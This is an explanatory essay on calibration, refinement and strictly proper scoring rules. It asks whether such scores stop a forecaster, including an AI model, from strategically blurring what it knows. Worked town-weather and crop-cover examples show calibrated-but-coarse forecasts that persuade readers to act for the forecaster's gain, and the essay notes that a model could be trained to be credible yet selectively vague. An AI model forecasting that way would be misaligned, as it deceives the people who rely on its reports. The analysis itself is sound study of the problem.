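# Do strictly proper scoring rules force an AI forecaster to report everything it knows?

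## What do calibration, refinement and a proper score measure?

A probability forecast assigns an uncertain event a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.8 for rain tomorrow. A scoring rule grades the forecast against the outcome. Meteorologists and statisticians developed much of the theory between 1950 and the 1980s, when they wanted a fair way to compare weather forecasters. Machine learning researchers have since used the same rules to train models. For example, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, trained a language model to search dated news articles and forecast events from a prediction market, rewarding each forecast according to its score once the event had resolved.

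A forecaster can be right on average and still say less than it knows. If it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, the record is accurate, but the forecaster may have given all those days the same number even though it could tell the near-certain ones from the doubtful ones.

### Three forecasters in one town

Suppose a town has two kinds of day, equally common. The chance of rain is 80% on one kind and 20% on the other, so it rains on half of all days. Three forecasters work there. The 80/20 forecaster can tell which kind of day it is and gives the true chance, 80% or 20%. The 60/40 forecaster says 60% on two-thirds of the 80% days and 40% on the rest, and says 40% on two-thirds of the 20% days and 60% on the rest. The constant forecaster says 50% every day.

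All three forecasters are calibrated, meaning that the event happens in a fraction p of the cases where the forecast is p. If Y = 1 for rain and Y = 0 for a dry day, then P(Y = 1 | forecast = p) = p for every p the forecaster uses. For example, when the 60/40 forecaster gives a 60% forecast, two-thirds of those mornings are 80% days and one-third are 20% days, so rain follows with frequency (2/3)(0.8) + (1/3)(0.2) = 0.6.

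Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, not of any single forecast. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, cite the UK Met Office's explanation that an 80% forecast of rain is not wrong just because a garden stays dry. The test is whether rain comes on about 80% of such days over a long run. They also reproduce a table from 1920 with 123 rain forecasts. Fifteen of these were between 40% and 49%, and rain followed eight of them, or 53%, so the forecaster was a little too low in that range.

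Calibration is also easy to achieve. The constant forecaster is calibrated but doesn't help anyone who already knows the town's climate, as DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) point out in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, recall a 1998 result that a forecasting procedure can guarantee calibration in the long run whatever the outcomes, without using any meteorology. An expert who knows the true chances can also merge high and low forecasts and still pass a calibration test, which is the starting point of *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024).

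### Scores that favour the honest number

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that forecasters who knew how the Bureau would grade them could end up "playing the system" and announce something other than what they expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that would give them no reason to do this. For a yes-or-no event, the modern Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Brier added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his original score runs from 0 to 2, twice the modern figure. In his worked example, rain fell on three days out of ten. The forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, while forecasting 30% every day would have scored 0.42.

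The other standard choice is the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. This is −ln p if it rains and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. The two scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives 0% to something that then happens, the penalty is 1 under the modern Brier score, which is the maximum, but infinite under the log score.

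Why does Brier's rule favour honesty? Let the forecaster's actual probability of rain be q and the announced one p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p, and the squared term is zero only at p = q, so the honest number is the only best report. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if no other report beats the honest one in expectation, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. They trace the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least as far back as I. J. Good in 1952. Both the Brier score and the log score are strictly proper.

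Many reasonable-looking scoring rules are not proper. One example is the absolute error, |p − y|. When the probability of the event is 80%, the expected loss is 0.8 − 0.6p, which falls as p rises. A forecaster who exaggerates and reports 100% can therefore expect a loss of 0.20, compared with 0.32 for the honest 80%.

A score's divergence is the expected extra loss from reporting p when the true probability is q. If L(q, p) is the expected loss, the divergence is D(q, p) = L(q, p) − L(q, q). For the Brier score this is (p − q)², and for the log score it is q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Reporting 50% when the true probability is 80% adds 0.09 to the expected loss under the Brier score and 0.193 under the log score.

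Over a long run the town's three forecasters can expect these average scores:

| Forecaster | Calibrated | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | yes | 0.16 | 0.500 |
| 60/40 | yes | 0.24 | 0.673 |
| Always 50 | yes | 0.25 | 0.693 |

Every forecaster in the table is calibrated, so the differences come from refinement, which is how well the forecasts separate cases with different chances of the event. Frederick Sanders in 1963 and Allan Murphy in 1972 showed that the Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part, and DeGroot and Fienberg extended the split to every strictly proper score.

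### Refinement, garbling and the Blackwell order

Brier had already seen that good agreement between forecasts and frequencies was not enough, and that the most useful forecasts were generally those near 0 or 1. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (Masnadi-Shirazi, 2013) lists sharpness, resolution and sufficiency as names for more or less this quality. The terms are not always interchangeable. Gneiting and Raftery use sharpness to mean a property of the forecasts alone, so an overconfident forecaster can be very sharp and badly wrong.

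DeGroot and Fienberg's definition of refinement is comparative. Calibrated forecaster A is at least as refined as calibrated forecaster B if somebody who hears only A's forecasts, and has a source of random numbers, could produce forecasts with the same statistical behaviour as B's. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, describes this as passing A's prediction through a noisy channel. Formally, let a(x) be how often A says x and b(y) how often B says y. There must be probabilities h(y | x), for announcing y after hearing x, such that for every y

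Σₓ h(y | x) a(x) = b(y) and Σₓ h(y | x) x a(x) = y b(y).

The left-hand condition reproduces how often B says each thing. The right-hand one keeps the new forecasts calibrated.

In the town, an ordinary die can turn the 80/20 forecaster into the 60/40 one. When the forecaster says 80%, we roll the die and announce 60% on a one to four and 40% on a five or six. When the forecaster says 20%, we swap the two announcements. We then announce 60% with frequency (1/2)(2/3) + (1/2)(1/3) = 1/2, as required. The right-hand sum is (2/3)(0.8)(1/2) + (1/3)(0.2)(1/2) = 0.3, which equals 0.6 × 1/2.

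Economists call the result a garbling, meaning a forecast or other signal that can be made from another by adding noise or merging values, without any new information. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, writes this as a matrix equation, P = QM. Each row of Q gives the chances of the original signals in one state of the world. For the 80/20 forecaster, the row for rainy days is (0.8, 0.2) and the row for dry days is (0.2, 0.8). M describes the die and has rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). Multiplying Q by M gives (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), which are the rows for the 60/40 forecaster. No die can turn the 60/40 forecasts back into the 80/20 forecasts, because any announcement based only on the 60% and 40% forecasts covers a mixture of days from those two groups, and it will rain on between 40% and 60% of them.

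Coarsening is narrower than garbling in one respect, because it refers to what the forecaster could have said. Liang defines it for partitions, which are ways of sorting cases into groups. One partition is a coarsening of another if it only merges the other's groups. For example, putting all the town's days in one group gives the constant forecaster. A slightly wider sense is useful for forecasters, in which coarsening means giving the same or blurred forecasts to cases the forecaster could tell apart. Coarsening is strategic when the forecaster does it to influence the reader.

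Someone who recognises the kind of day and then rolls the die is coarsening. Someone with a poor barometer, which picks the right kind of day two times in three, will also say 60% or 40%, but those are the best numbers that person can give. Their forecasting records are identical. Masnadi-Shirazi argues that two calibrated forecasters with the same data must make the same predictions, so refinement depends on the data and not on the forecaster. But the argument holds only if different information always leads to different forecasts, which isn't true for a forecaster who coarsens.

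Garbling also gives a way to rank sources of information by usefulness. In the Blackwell order, which goes back to David Blackwell's 1951 and 1953 papers on comparing experiments, one source ranks above another if the second is a garbling of the first. By Blackwell's theorem, which Liang proves, this holds exactly when the first source is at least as useful as the second to every decision-maker, whatever their stakes and prior beliefs.

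Suppose a farmer can pay 30 a day to cover a crop or risk losing 100 to rain. Covering is cheaper on average when the chance of rain is above 30%. With the 80/20 forecasts, the farmer covers the crop only on 80% days, and the expected cost averages 25 a day. With the 60/40 forecasts or the constant forecast, the farmer covers it every day, at a cost of 30. If covering costs 50, the average costs are 35 for the 80/20 forecasts, 45 for the 60/40 forecasts and 50 for the constant forecast. If covering costs 10, the farmer always covers the crop, and all three forecasts are worth the same. The 80/20 forecasts never lead to a higher expected cost than the other two, whatever the price of covering.

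The order is only partial, which DeGroot considers a drawback of so strong a comparison. For example, a calibrated newcomer with a radar might say 100% on one day in four and 33⅓% on all other days. Neither this forecaster nor the 80/20 one is a garbling of the other, since the newcomer's forecasts go up to 100% and the other's go down to 20%. The newcomer does worse on the Brier score (0.167 against 0.160) but better on the log score (0.477 against 0.500). Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, thought it plausible that the ranking of such pairs would depend on the score, and here it does. When one calibrated forecaster is a garbling of another, all strictly proper scores rank them in the same order.

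### Refined relative to what?

DeGroot and Fienberg's most refined forecaster says only 0% or 100% and is never wrong. A forecaster who knows only the kind of day can't match that. Maximal refinement therefore has to be a weaker standard: reporting the true probability of the event given all the information in a stated set. For an AI forecaster, there are at least three sets to choose from.

The widest set of evidence is the input, which is everything available to the model, including any archive it can search. A narrower set is the evidence the model has looked up. Ye and colleagues consider the best forecast from each set and compare both with the probability the model reports. The information gap is the loss from not gathering available evidence, and the reporting gap is the loss from not reporting the best probability given the evidence gathered.

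The town's three forecasters fit this scheme. Suppose an archive of satellite images reveals the kind of day, but a model opens only the poor barometer's reading and then forecasts 50% whatever the reading is. The best possible Brier score is 0.16 with the archive and 0.24 with the reading, and the model gets 0.25. The information gap is therefore 0.08 and the reporting gap is 0.01.

The remaining set is what the model represents internally, meaning the distinctions that survive in its computation after it has read the evidence. A model may open the barometer reading but process it so badly that high and low readings leave no usable difference in its internal state. Then 50% is the most refined forecast it can give, and the reporting gap reflects a lack of ability. If the internal state does differ between high and low readings but the answer stays the same, the model is coarsening. The sets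 are nested. With the model's parameters fixed, its internal state depends only on what it has read, plus perhaps some random noise, so the state is a garbling of what it has read, which is in turn a selection from the input. A forecast can therefore be maximally refined relative to the model's internal state and very coarse relative to the input.

Developers already use strictly proper scores to get truthful probabilities from language models. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five of them as training rewards. The same truthful report has the best expected score under all five, yet the trained models behaved differently. This is a reason to separate what the scores imply in principle from what training produces. Let I be a fixed set of information, and let q(I) be the probability of the event given I. The question in principle is whether q(I) is the only forecast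 based on I that has the lowest expected score, or whether some coarser version of it does equally well.

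## What can a forecaster gain by being calibrated but coarse?

If people check only whether the town's forecasters are calibrated, and nobody scores them, the 80/20 forecaster can pass with any of the three sets of forecasts. A forecaster who doesn't care what people do with the forecast has no reason to prefer one set over another, but one who earns a commission on crop covers does.

### A game with a calibration test

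Atulya Jain and Vianney Perchet study this situation as a repeated game in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*. Each day the forecaster works out the true chance of rain from past weather and announces a number. The reader acts on it, and then both see whether it rains. Their payoffs depend on the reader's action and the weather, but they may want different things. The reader doesn't know how the weather behaves or how the forecaster picks the announcements, and relies only on the record of past announcements and weather.

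Let N(f) be the number of days on which the forecaster has said f, and r(f) the fraction of those days on which it rained. Up to a constant factor, the record passes the test after T days if

Σ_f (N(f)/T) · |r(f) − f| ≤ ε_T.

As long as the record passes, the reader treats the forecast as correct and chooses the best action given it, breaking ties in the forecaster's favour. When the record fails, the reader stops following the forecasts until the record passes again, and the forecaster incurs a penalty on each failing day. The tolerance ε_T shrinks towards zero as the record grows, but slowly enough that an honest forecaster rarely fails. Jain and Perchet assume a large penalty because a forecaster might accept a small one.

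In the running example, each day in the town repeats the previous day's weather with probability 80%, so the chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. Over ten sample days with a tolerance of 0.1, an 80/20 record passes the calibration test, and so does a vaguer 60/40 record. Somebody who exaggerates by saying 100% after wet days and 0% after dry days fails, because one of the five "100%" days stays dry and it rains on one of the five "0%" days.

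### Which forecasts pass

We can say exactly how vague a forecaster can be while staying calibrated. In the town, the true probability is 80% on half of all days and 20% on the other half. Pooling some of the cases and giving each pool its average probability produces a mean-preserving contraction of this distribution. The mean stays at 50% and the spread can only shrink. DeGroot and Fienberg used the two equations that define a contraction to compare calibrated forecasters, so this is garbling again, described in terms of the distribution of forecasts.

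Lemma 1 of *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* shows that a calibrated forecaster's long-run distribution of forecasts must be a mean-preserving contraction of the distribution that truthful forecasting would produce. It also shows that the forecaster can achieve any such contraction that has finitely many forecast values. The lemma applies to stationary and ergodic processes, whose statistics don't drift and whose long-run frequencies are the same on every run.

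Each number a calibrated forecaster uses must equal the average of the true probabilities on the days it uses that number. The forecaster can't see the day's weather in advance, so over a long run the differences between outcomes and true probabilities average out. On days with a 60% forecast, for example, the frequency of rain therefore approaches the average of the true probabilities. If the forecaster is calibrated, that frequency also approaches 60%, so the true probabilities must average 60%.

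To produce a particular contraction, the forecaster looks at the day's true probability and draws the announcement at random, using fixed chances that make the average true probability in each pool equal the announced one. The previous section used a die to do this for the 60/40 forecasts. Because the true probabilities occur with stable frequencies, the record approaches the intended one, and the fraction of days on which the forecaster fails the test shrinks toward zero.

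### Choosing the most profitable blur

Economists already had a theory of how to pick the best contraction. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge starts with a 30% probability of guilt and convicts at 50% or more. The prosecutor designs the investigation, for example by choosing which forensic tests to order, and must then report the full result. An investigation that always uncovers the truth leads to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent, which gives a guilty result in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which meets the judge's threshold, so the judge convicts them all despite knowing why the prosecutor designed the investigation that way.

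This problem is a special case of Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender commits to a rule for what the receiver will learn, and the receiver updates by Bayes's rule and acts. The receiver's possible beliefs only have to average out to the starting belief, as they do here: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%.

According to Theorem 1 of *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, the most an informed forecaster can earn per day in the long run is the value of a persuasion problem. The hidden state is the day's true probability, whereas in the prosecutor's problem it was guilt or innocence. The prosecutor can make the judge certain, but the town's forecaster can't give forecasts above 80% or below 20% for long.

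The proof first bounds the forecaster's payoff, then shows that the forecaster can reach the bound. A forecaster who always passes earns the payoff from the reader's responses, averaged over the forecast distribution. By Lemma 1 that distribution is a contraction, so the average can't exceed the value of the best contraction. Occasionally failing on purpose could raise the payoff by changing the mix of weather on the passing days, but Jain and Perchet show that this gain is at most proportional to the number of failures, and the assumed penalty is larger. The forecaster reaches the bound by applying the best persuasion rule afresh each day.

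The prosecutor's scheme depends on a binding commitment to report whatever the investigation finds, which can look unrealistic. The theorem also removes the need for this commitment, because the threat of failing the test is enough to replace it in the forecasting game.

In the crop-cover example, rain costs an uncovered farmer 100, so at a price of 50 the farmer buys a cover whenever the forecast is 50% or more. With 80/20 forecasts, the farmer buys on half of all days. A forecaster who said 50% every day would still pass the calibration test, but the farmer would buy every day. That would double the commission and cost the farmer, on average, 15 a day more than truthful forecasts would. Even if the farmer bought only at 51% or more, the forecaster could say 51% on about 97% of days and 20% on the rest, and still pass the test.

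If the cover instead costs 60, the farmer buys only when the forecast is at least 60%, so a constant forecast of 50% sells none. The calibrated plan that sells the most cover is to say 60% on all the 80% days and half of the 20% days, and 20% on the remaining days. Two-thirds of the days with a 60% forecast are 80% days, so the average chance on those days is 60%, as calibration requires. The farmer buys on 75% of days, compared with 50% under truthful forecasts, and the farmer's average cost rises from 40 to 50, which is no better than having no forecasts. This plan resembles the prosecutor's because every 80% day gets the high forecast, and that forecast is just high enough to make the farmer buy.

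Kamenica and Gentzkow find the best plan by plotting the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief and drawing the lowest concave curve that never falls below it. The height of that curve at the average belief is the most the sender can get. For the 60-a-day cover, the payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at a forecast of 60%. The concave curve rises in a straight line from 0 at 20% to 1 at 60%, so its height at the average belief of 50% is 0.75. The sender should reveal nothing if the payoff is concave and everything if it is convex. A forecaster who shares the farmer's costs has a convex payoff and should reveal everything, so the incentive to blur comes from the conflict of interest.

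Expertise still helps, though. For weather like the town's, Jain and Perchet prove that a calibrated but uninformed forecaster can secure roughly the payoff from always announcing the long-run average. With covers at 60, that payoff is zero, while the expert sells on three days out of four by knowing which days to mix together.

Jain and Perchet also apply the theory to a financial platform that forecasts whether a market will be in a high or low state. The state persists from one day to the next with probability 95%, so the truthful forecasts of a high state are 5% and 95%. Precise forecasts improve the platform's reputation, but it also wants users to spend time on the site, and they spend more when a forecast leaves them more to find out. For suitable weights on these two aims, the platform does best by announcing 15% and 85%. When the true probability is 5%, it announces 15% with probability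 8/9 and 85% otherwise. When the true probability is 95%, it announces 85% with probability 8/9 and 15% otherwise. A user who invests on the high forecast and stays out on the low one is then wrong on 15% of days instead of 5%. The weights are illustrative rather than estimated from a real platform, so the example shows that coarse forecasts can be optimal but not how often they are.

### Allowing a little miscalibration

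Real records are never perfectly calibrated, so a reader has to tolerate some error. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) work out how a self-interested forecaster would use this tolerance. In their main case, the forecaster's payoff depends only on the reader's action, and the average absolute gap between forecast and true frequency can be at most ε.

Feng and Tang prove that some best predictor has two cut-offs, with exactly calibrated forecasts between them. Any errors above the upper cut-off make the forecast too high, and any errors below the lower cut-off make it too low. They call the first kind overconfident and the second underconfident, but both push the forecast towards certainty, so a forecast of 5% for a 10% event is overconfident in the everyday sense. A point of error uses the same amount of the budget wherever it falls, so the forecaster makes its errors where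 they raise its payoff most. As a result, the payoffs from the forecasts in each tail lie on a straight line, and the two lines are equally steep.

Feng and Tang build such a predictor in two steps, by pooling cases into a calibrated forecast and then shifting some of the numbers. Applying their solution for a reader with two actions to the 60-a-day cover gives these results:

| Forecasts | Days on which the farmer buys | Farmer's average cost |
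|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50 |
| Truthful 80/20 | 50% | 40 |
| Best calibrated | 75% | 50 |
| Best with ε = 0.05 | 87.5% | 55 |
| Best with ε = 0.10 | 100% | 60 |

With a budget of 0.05, the forecaster puts three-quarters of the 20% days in the pool. It rains on about 54% of the pooled days, but the forecaster reports 60% for them. The farmer would then be better off ignoring the forecasts.

But a stricter test isn't always better for the reader. Feng and Tang give an example with three types of event, which have chances of about 10%, 85% and 100%. If the forecaster must be perfectly calibrated, it merges the 85% and 100% events into a single forecast of 90%. With an error budget of 0.05, it can forecast 90% for the 85% events alone, without including the certain events to raise the average. The reader then gets an accurate forecast of 100% for the certain events, and can take a valuable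 action that is safe only under certainty. The reader's expected payoff is 0 with no error allowed and about 2.2 at a budget of 0.05, although it dips below zero in between and falls far below zero at larger budgets. So a rule against bias can encourage coarsening, which in this case hurts the reader more than a small bias would.

### Learning to persuade from data

The forecasters so far know the true probabilities. A machine learning model has only examples, and there are often so many possible inputs that most never appear twice. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows that strategic forecasting is still possible in this setting. It replaces full calibration with decision calibration, which requires the forecasts to be right on average over all the cases that lead the reader to a given action. For example, suppose a forecaster says 70% on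 half of the days when the true probability is 80%, and 90% on the other half. These forecasts aren't calibrated, but if the farmer buys a cover at either number, the errors cancel and the forecasts are decision-calibrated.

Training runs two opposing procedures in repeated rounds. One picks the predictor that gives the sender the highest payoff after penalties for miscalibration, and the other raises the penalty on whichever calibration condition the predictor violates most. Tang and colleagues prove that averaging over the rounds gives a nearly optimal decision-calibrated predictor within a chosen class. The data required grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors in the class and doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. With one reader, the sender does about as well as a Bayesian persuader who knows the whole distribution but can send only signals available from that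 class.

The proof assumes a subroutine that finds the best predictor in the class for any set of penalties. For neural networks, gradient descent can only approximate this subroutine. The sender may have good intentions. Tang and colleagues suggest that a government could use farming forecasts to steer growers towards a more varied food supply. But the method works for any payoff, so a developer could train a model to be both credible and selectively vague.

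### What calibration still gives the reader

Calibration protects the reader from one important kind of regret. Regret is the difference between what the reader earned and what some alternative policy would have earned on the same days. Jain and Perchet prove that a reader who always chooses the best response to calibrated forecasts has no long-run regret against any fixed action, even on just the days with a given forecast. This is because it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, so the best action for a 60% chance of rain is also the best single action for those days.

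Tang and colleagues extend this to approximate calibration and to rules that swap one action for another, such as "whenever I would have bought a cover, don't". If the decision calibration error is at most ε, no such rule increases the reader's payoff by more than 2L|A|ε, where |A| is the number of actions and L measures how strongly the payoff depends on the outcome. To prove this, they evaluate the actions as if the forecasts were the outcomes, which makes the reader's choices optimal by definition. Switching from outcomes to forecasts changes the calculated payoff by at most L|A|ε, and so does switching back.

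This guarantee doesn't force the forecaster to tell the reader everything, because it compares the reader's choices only with others based on the same forecasts. Whatever the forecaster left out affects both sides of that comparison equally. For example, the farmer pays 50 for a cover every day because the forecast is always 50%. Never buying a cover would also have cost 50 a day on average, so the farmer has no regret. Truthful forecasts would have saved the farmer 15 a day, but only by letting the farmer act differently on days that now have the same forecast, which a fixed action can't do.

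A reader who gives up on calibration and learns from experience may do no better. Jain and Perchet consider learners that favour the action that has earned the most so far after a given announcement, as many standard no-regret algorithms do. Against them, the forecaster can always secure the persuasion value and sometimes more. In one game with the town's weather, the best calibrated forecaster averages 2 per day. Against such a learner, the forecaster can announce "low" and "high" honestly for the first half of the game and then swap their meanings. Because the learner's running totals adjust slowly, the forecaster averages 28/11, or about 2.55.

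Another possible remedy is to change how we measure calibration error. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) observe that existing measures either guarantee readers no regret or make truthful reporting close to optimal for the forecaster, but not both. They design a measure that does both. Even under that measure, truthful reporting needn't be the only way to get a low error. In the town, for example, a constant forecast of 50% is still calibrated.

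## Why does a strictly proper score charge for coarsening?

The forecaster who says 50% every day and the cover seller who says 60% on three days in four both pass the calibration test, but under a strictly proper score they do worse than they would with honest 80/20 forecasts. The extra loss equals the average divergence between the true chance of rain and the number they announced. DeGroot and Fienberg proved the main steps for yes-or-no events, and Bröcker derived the general result for any finite number of outcomes.

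### Splitting the expected loss

Let F be the day's forecast, b the overall frequency of rain, and C = P(Y = 1 | F) the frequency of rain on days with that forecast. A forecaster is calibrated if C = F. Otherwise, C is the forecast that would have been right on average for those days, so we can call it the calibrated version of F.

Even an honest forecaster who reports the true chance q expects a loss of H(q) = L(q, q), which statisticians call the entropy of the score. For the Brier score it is q(1 − q), or 0.25 at 50% and 0.16 at 80% or 20%. The definition of divergence then gives L(q, p) = H(q) + D(q, p) for any report p.

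On days with forecast F it rains with frequency C, so the expected loss on those days is L(C, F) = H(C) + D(C, F). Averaging over all days gives

E[loss] = E[H(C)] + E[D(C, F)].

E[H(C)] is the refinement loss. To split it further, we can ask how someone who always reports b would do. The expected loss L(q, p) is q times the loss if it rains plus (1 − q) times the loss if it doesn't, so for a fixed report it is a straight line in q. Since C averages to b over all days, the average of L(C, b) is L(b, b) = H(b). But L(C, b) is also H(C) + D(C, b), so E[H(C)] = H(b) − E[D(C, b)]. Putting this into the equation for the loss gives

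E[loss] = H(b) − E[D(C, b)] + E[D(C, F)]
= uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration.

Uncertainty depends only on the climate. Resolution measures how far the frequencies of rain after different forecasts spread from the overall frequency. For the Brier score, it is the variance of C. Miscalibration is the average divergence between the frequency of rain after each forecast and the probability the forecaster announced.

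The table applies this to the town's three forecasters and to two people who exaggerate. One can tell the kind of day but says 100% instead of 80%, and 0% instead of 20%. The other has the poor barometer and says 90% instead of 60%, and 10% instead of 40%. The three middle columns show the parts of the Brier score.

| Forecasts | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Brier score | Log score |
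|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.500 |
| 60/40 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.673 |
| Always 50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 80/20, exaggerated to 100/0 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.20 | infinite |
| 60/40, exaggerated to 90/10 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.984 |

For the log score, in nats, the uncertainty is 0.693. The resolution is 0.193 for the 80/20 forecasts and 0.020 for the 60/40 forecasts.

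Miscalibration can be repaired. Anyone with a long record of the 90/10 forecasts can see that it rains on 60% of the "90%" days, and relabel them. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) prove that the refinement loss is what remains after the best possible relabelling. No relabelling of the 60/40 forecasts brings the loss below 0.24, because the record no longer shows which of the "60%" days were 80% days. Calibration loss and refinement loss also don't always fall together. When Berta and colleagues trained an image classifier, the total loss reached its minimum when neither part was at its own. They suggest stopping training when refinement loss is lowest and repairing calibration afterwards.

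### The cost of a garbling

Suppose forecast F₂ is a garbling of forecast F₁, and let C₁ and C₂ be their calibrated versions. F₂ depends only on F₁ and perhaps the roll of a die, which has no connection with the weather. The frequency of rain after a given value of F₂ is therefore the average of C₁ on the days with that value, or C₂ = E[C₁ | F₂].

Now fix a value of forecast 2. On those days C₂ is constant and C₁ averages to C₂. Because expected loss is a straight line in the true chance, the average of L(C₁, C₂) on those days is L(C₂, C₂), which is H(C₂). But L(C₁, C₂) is also H(C₁) + D(C₁, C₂). Averaging over all days gives

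E[H(C₂)] = E[H(C₁)] + E[D(C₁, C₂)].

So the refinement loss of the garbled forecast is higher by exactly the expected divergence between the calibrated versions. Uncertainty is the same for both forecasts, so the garbled one has lower resolution by the same amount. A divergence is never negative, and under a strictly proper score it is zero only when the two numbers are equal. Garbling therefore leaves resolution unchanged only if C₁ = C₂ on all but a negligible fraction of days.

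We can check this on the town. When the 60/40 forecaster says 60%, the true chance is 80% on two-thirds of the days and 20% on the rest. The expected Brier divergence is

(2/3)(0.8 − 0.6)² + (1/3)(0.2 − 0.6)² = 0.027 + 0.053 = 0.08.

By symmetry, the weighted average divergence is also 0.08 when the forecast is 40%, which equals the gap between 0.24 and 0.16. The log score works the same way. When the forecast is 60%, the divergence is 0.092 if the true chance is 80% and 0.335 if it is 20%. The weighted average is 0.173, the gap between 0.673 and 0.500.

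The cover seller forecasts 60% on three days in four, mixing the days in the same proportions, and forecasts honestly on the rest. The seller's Brier score is therefore 0.16 + (3/4)(0.08) = 0.22. The scheme adds 0.06 a day to the Brier score, although a calibration test would not penalize it.

### Why the charge is never zero

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews a theorem that describes all well-behaved proper scores by their entropy curves. A score is proper if its entropy H is concave and the expected loss from each report p is a straight line that touches the curve at p and never goes below it. The score is strictly proper if the curve is strictly concave, meaning it has no straight segments.

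For the Brier score, the curve is q(1 − q), where q is the true chance. A forecaster who always says 50% has an expected score of 0.25 whatever the true chance is, which is a horizontal line touching the top of the curve. When the true chance is 80%, the curve's height is 0.16, and the gap of 0.09 is the divergence. Merging equal numbers of 80% and 20% days into a single 50% forecast raises the expected score from 0.16, the curve's average height at those two points, to 0.25, its height at their midpoint. The same happens for any two different chances, because a strictly concave curve is always higher at the midpoint than its average height at the two points.

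DeGroot and Fienberg show why the curve of a strictly proper score can't have a straight stretch. (They treat scores as rewards, so their curve is convex instead of concave.) If it had one, a single line would touch the curve along the whole stretch. The report belonging to that line would then be a best report for several different true chances, so the honest report would not always be the only best one.

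A score that is proper but not strictly proper can let a forecaster coarsen without penalty. Suppose we grade forecasters by what one farmer pays when cover costs 10. An honest forecast does at least as well as any other, since it leads the farmer to the cheapest choice. But the farmer buys cover at any forecast above 10%, so the entropy curve is flat from 10% upwards, and "50% every day" gets the same grade as the 80/20 forecasts.

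### Adding up over many farmers

The Brier score avoids this because it combines the losses of farmers facing every possible price. In *Calibrating sufficiently*, Tasche (2021) proves that the Brier score is twice a decision-maker's cost-weighted error, averaged evenly over all cost ratios. In the crop example, this error is how much more the farmer pays than with perfect foresight, as a fraction of the 100 at stake.

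Compared with the 60/40 forecasts, the 80/20 forecasts save the farmer nothing if cover costs less than 20 or more than 80. They save 10 a day at prices between 40 and 60. The saving rises steadily from 0 to 10 as the price goes from 20 to 40, and falls steadily back to 0 as it goes from 60 to 80. The average saving over all prices from 0 to 100 is 4, or 0.04 of the amount at stake, and doubling this gives 0.08 again. The score penalizes coarsening because coarsening would always leave some farmer worse off.

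Other strictly proper scores weight the prices differently. The weight at each price is the curvature of the score's entropy curve. For the Brier score, this is 2 at every price. For the log score, it is 1/(t(1 − t)) when cover costs t times the amount at stake, so cheap and expensive covers count for much more than mid-priced ones.

When one calibrated forecast is a garbling of another, these weights don't affect the ranking, because no farmer does better with the garbling. Otherwise the weights can affect it. The newcomer with a radar, whose forecasts go up to 100%, serves farmers better than the 80/20 forecaster if cover costs between 60 and 100, and worse if it costs between 20 and 60. This is why the log score, which puts heavy weight on the highest prices, ranks the newcomer first and the Brier score doesn't. According to a theorem that DeGroot and Fienberg cite, a calibrated forecaster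 is at least as refined as another exactly when the average of every convex function over its forecasts is at least as high. For every strictly proper score, −H is such a function. If neither forecaster is a garbling of the other, each will therefore rank higher under some strictly proper scores.

The inequality also doesn't show that a lower-ranked forecast is worthless to someone who hears both. Suppose a second weather station has the same record as the 60/40 forecaster, but its errors on wet days and on dry days are unrelated to those of the 80/20 forecaster. Its Brier score is still 0.24. But its forecasts weren't derived from the 80/20 ones, so a reader who combined the two sources could reach about 0.156, slightly better than the 80/20 forecaster's 0.16. Tasche gives a similar example with two independent measurements. One is at least as useful as the other at every cost ratio, but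 using both is better still.

### Better informed but badly calibrated

Resolution and miscalibration, the two parts of the decomposition, can move the score in opposite directions, so a better-informed forecaster can score worse. The person with the poor barometer who says 90/10 knows more than the constant forecaster, but has a Brier score of 0.33 against 0.25. Using the barometer improves the score by 0.01 through resolution, and exaggerating worsens it by 0.09 through miscalibration. If the person said 70/30 instead, the miscalibration would also be 0.01, and the two forecasters would have the same Brier score. Their log score would still be slightly worse than the constant forecaster's, at 0.696 against 0.693.

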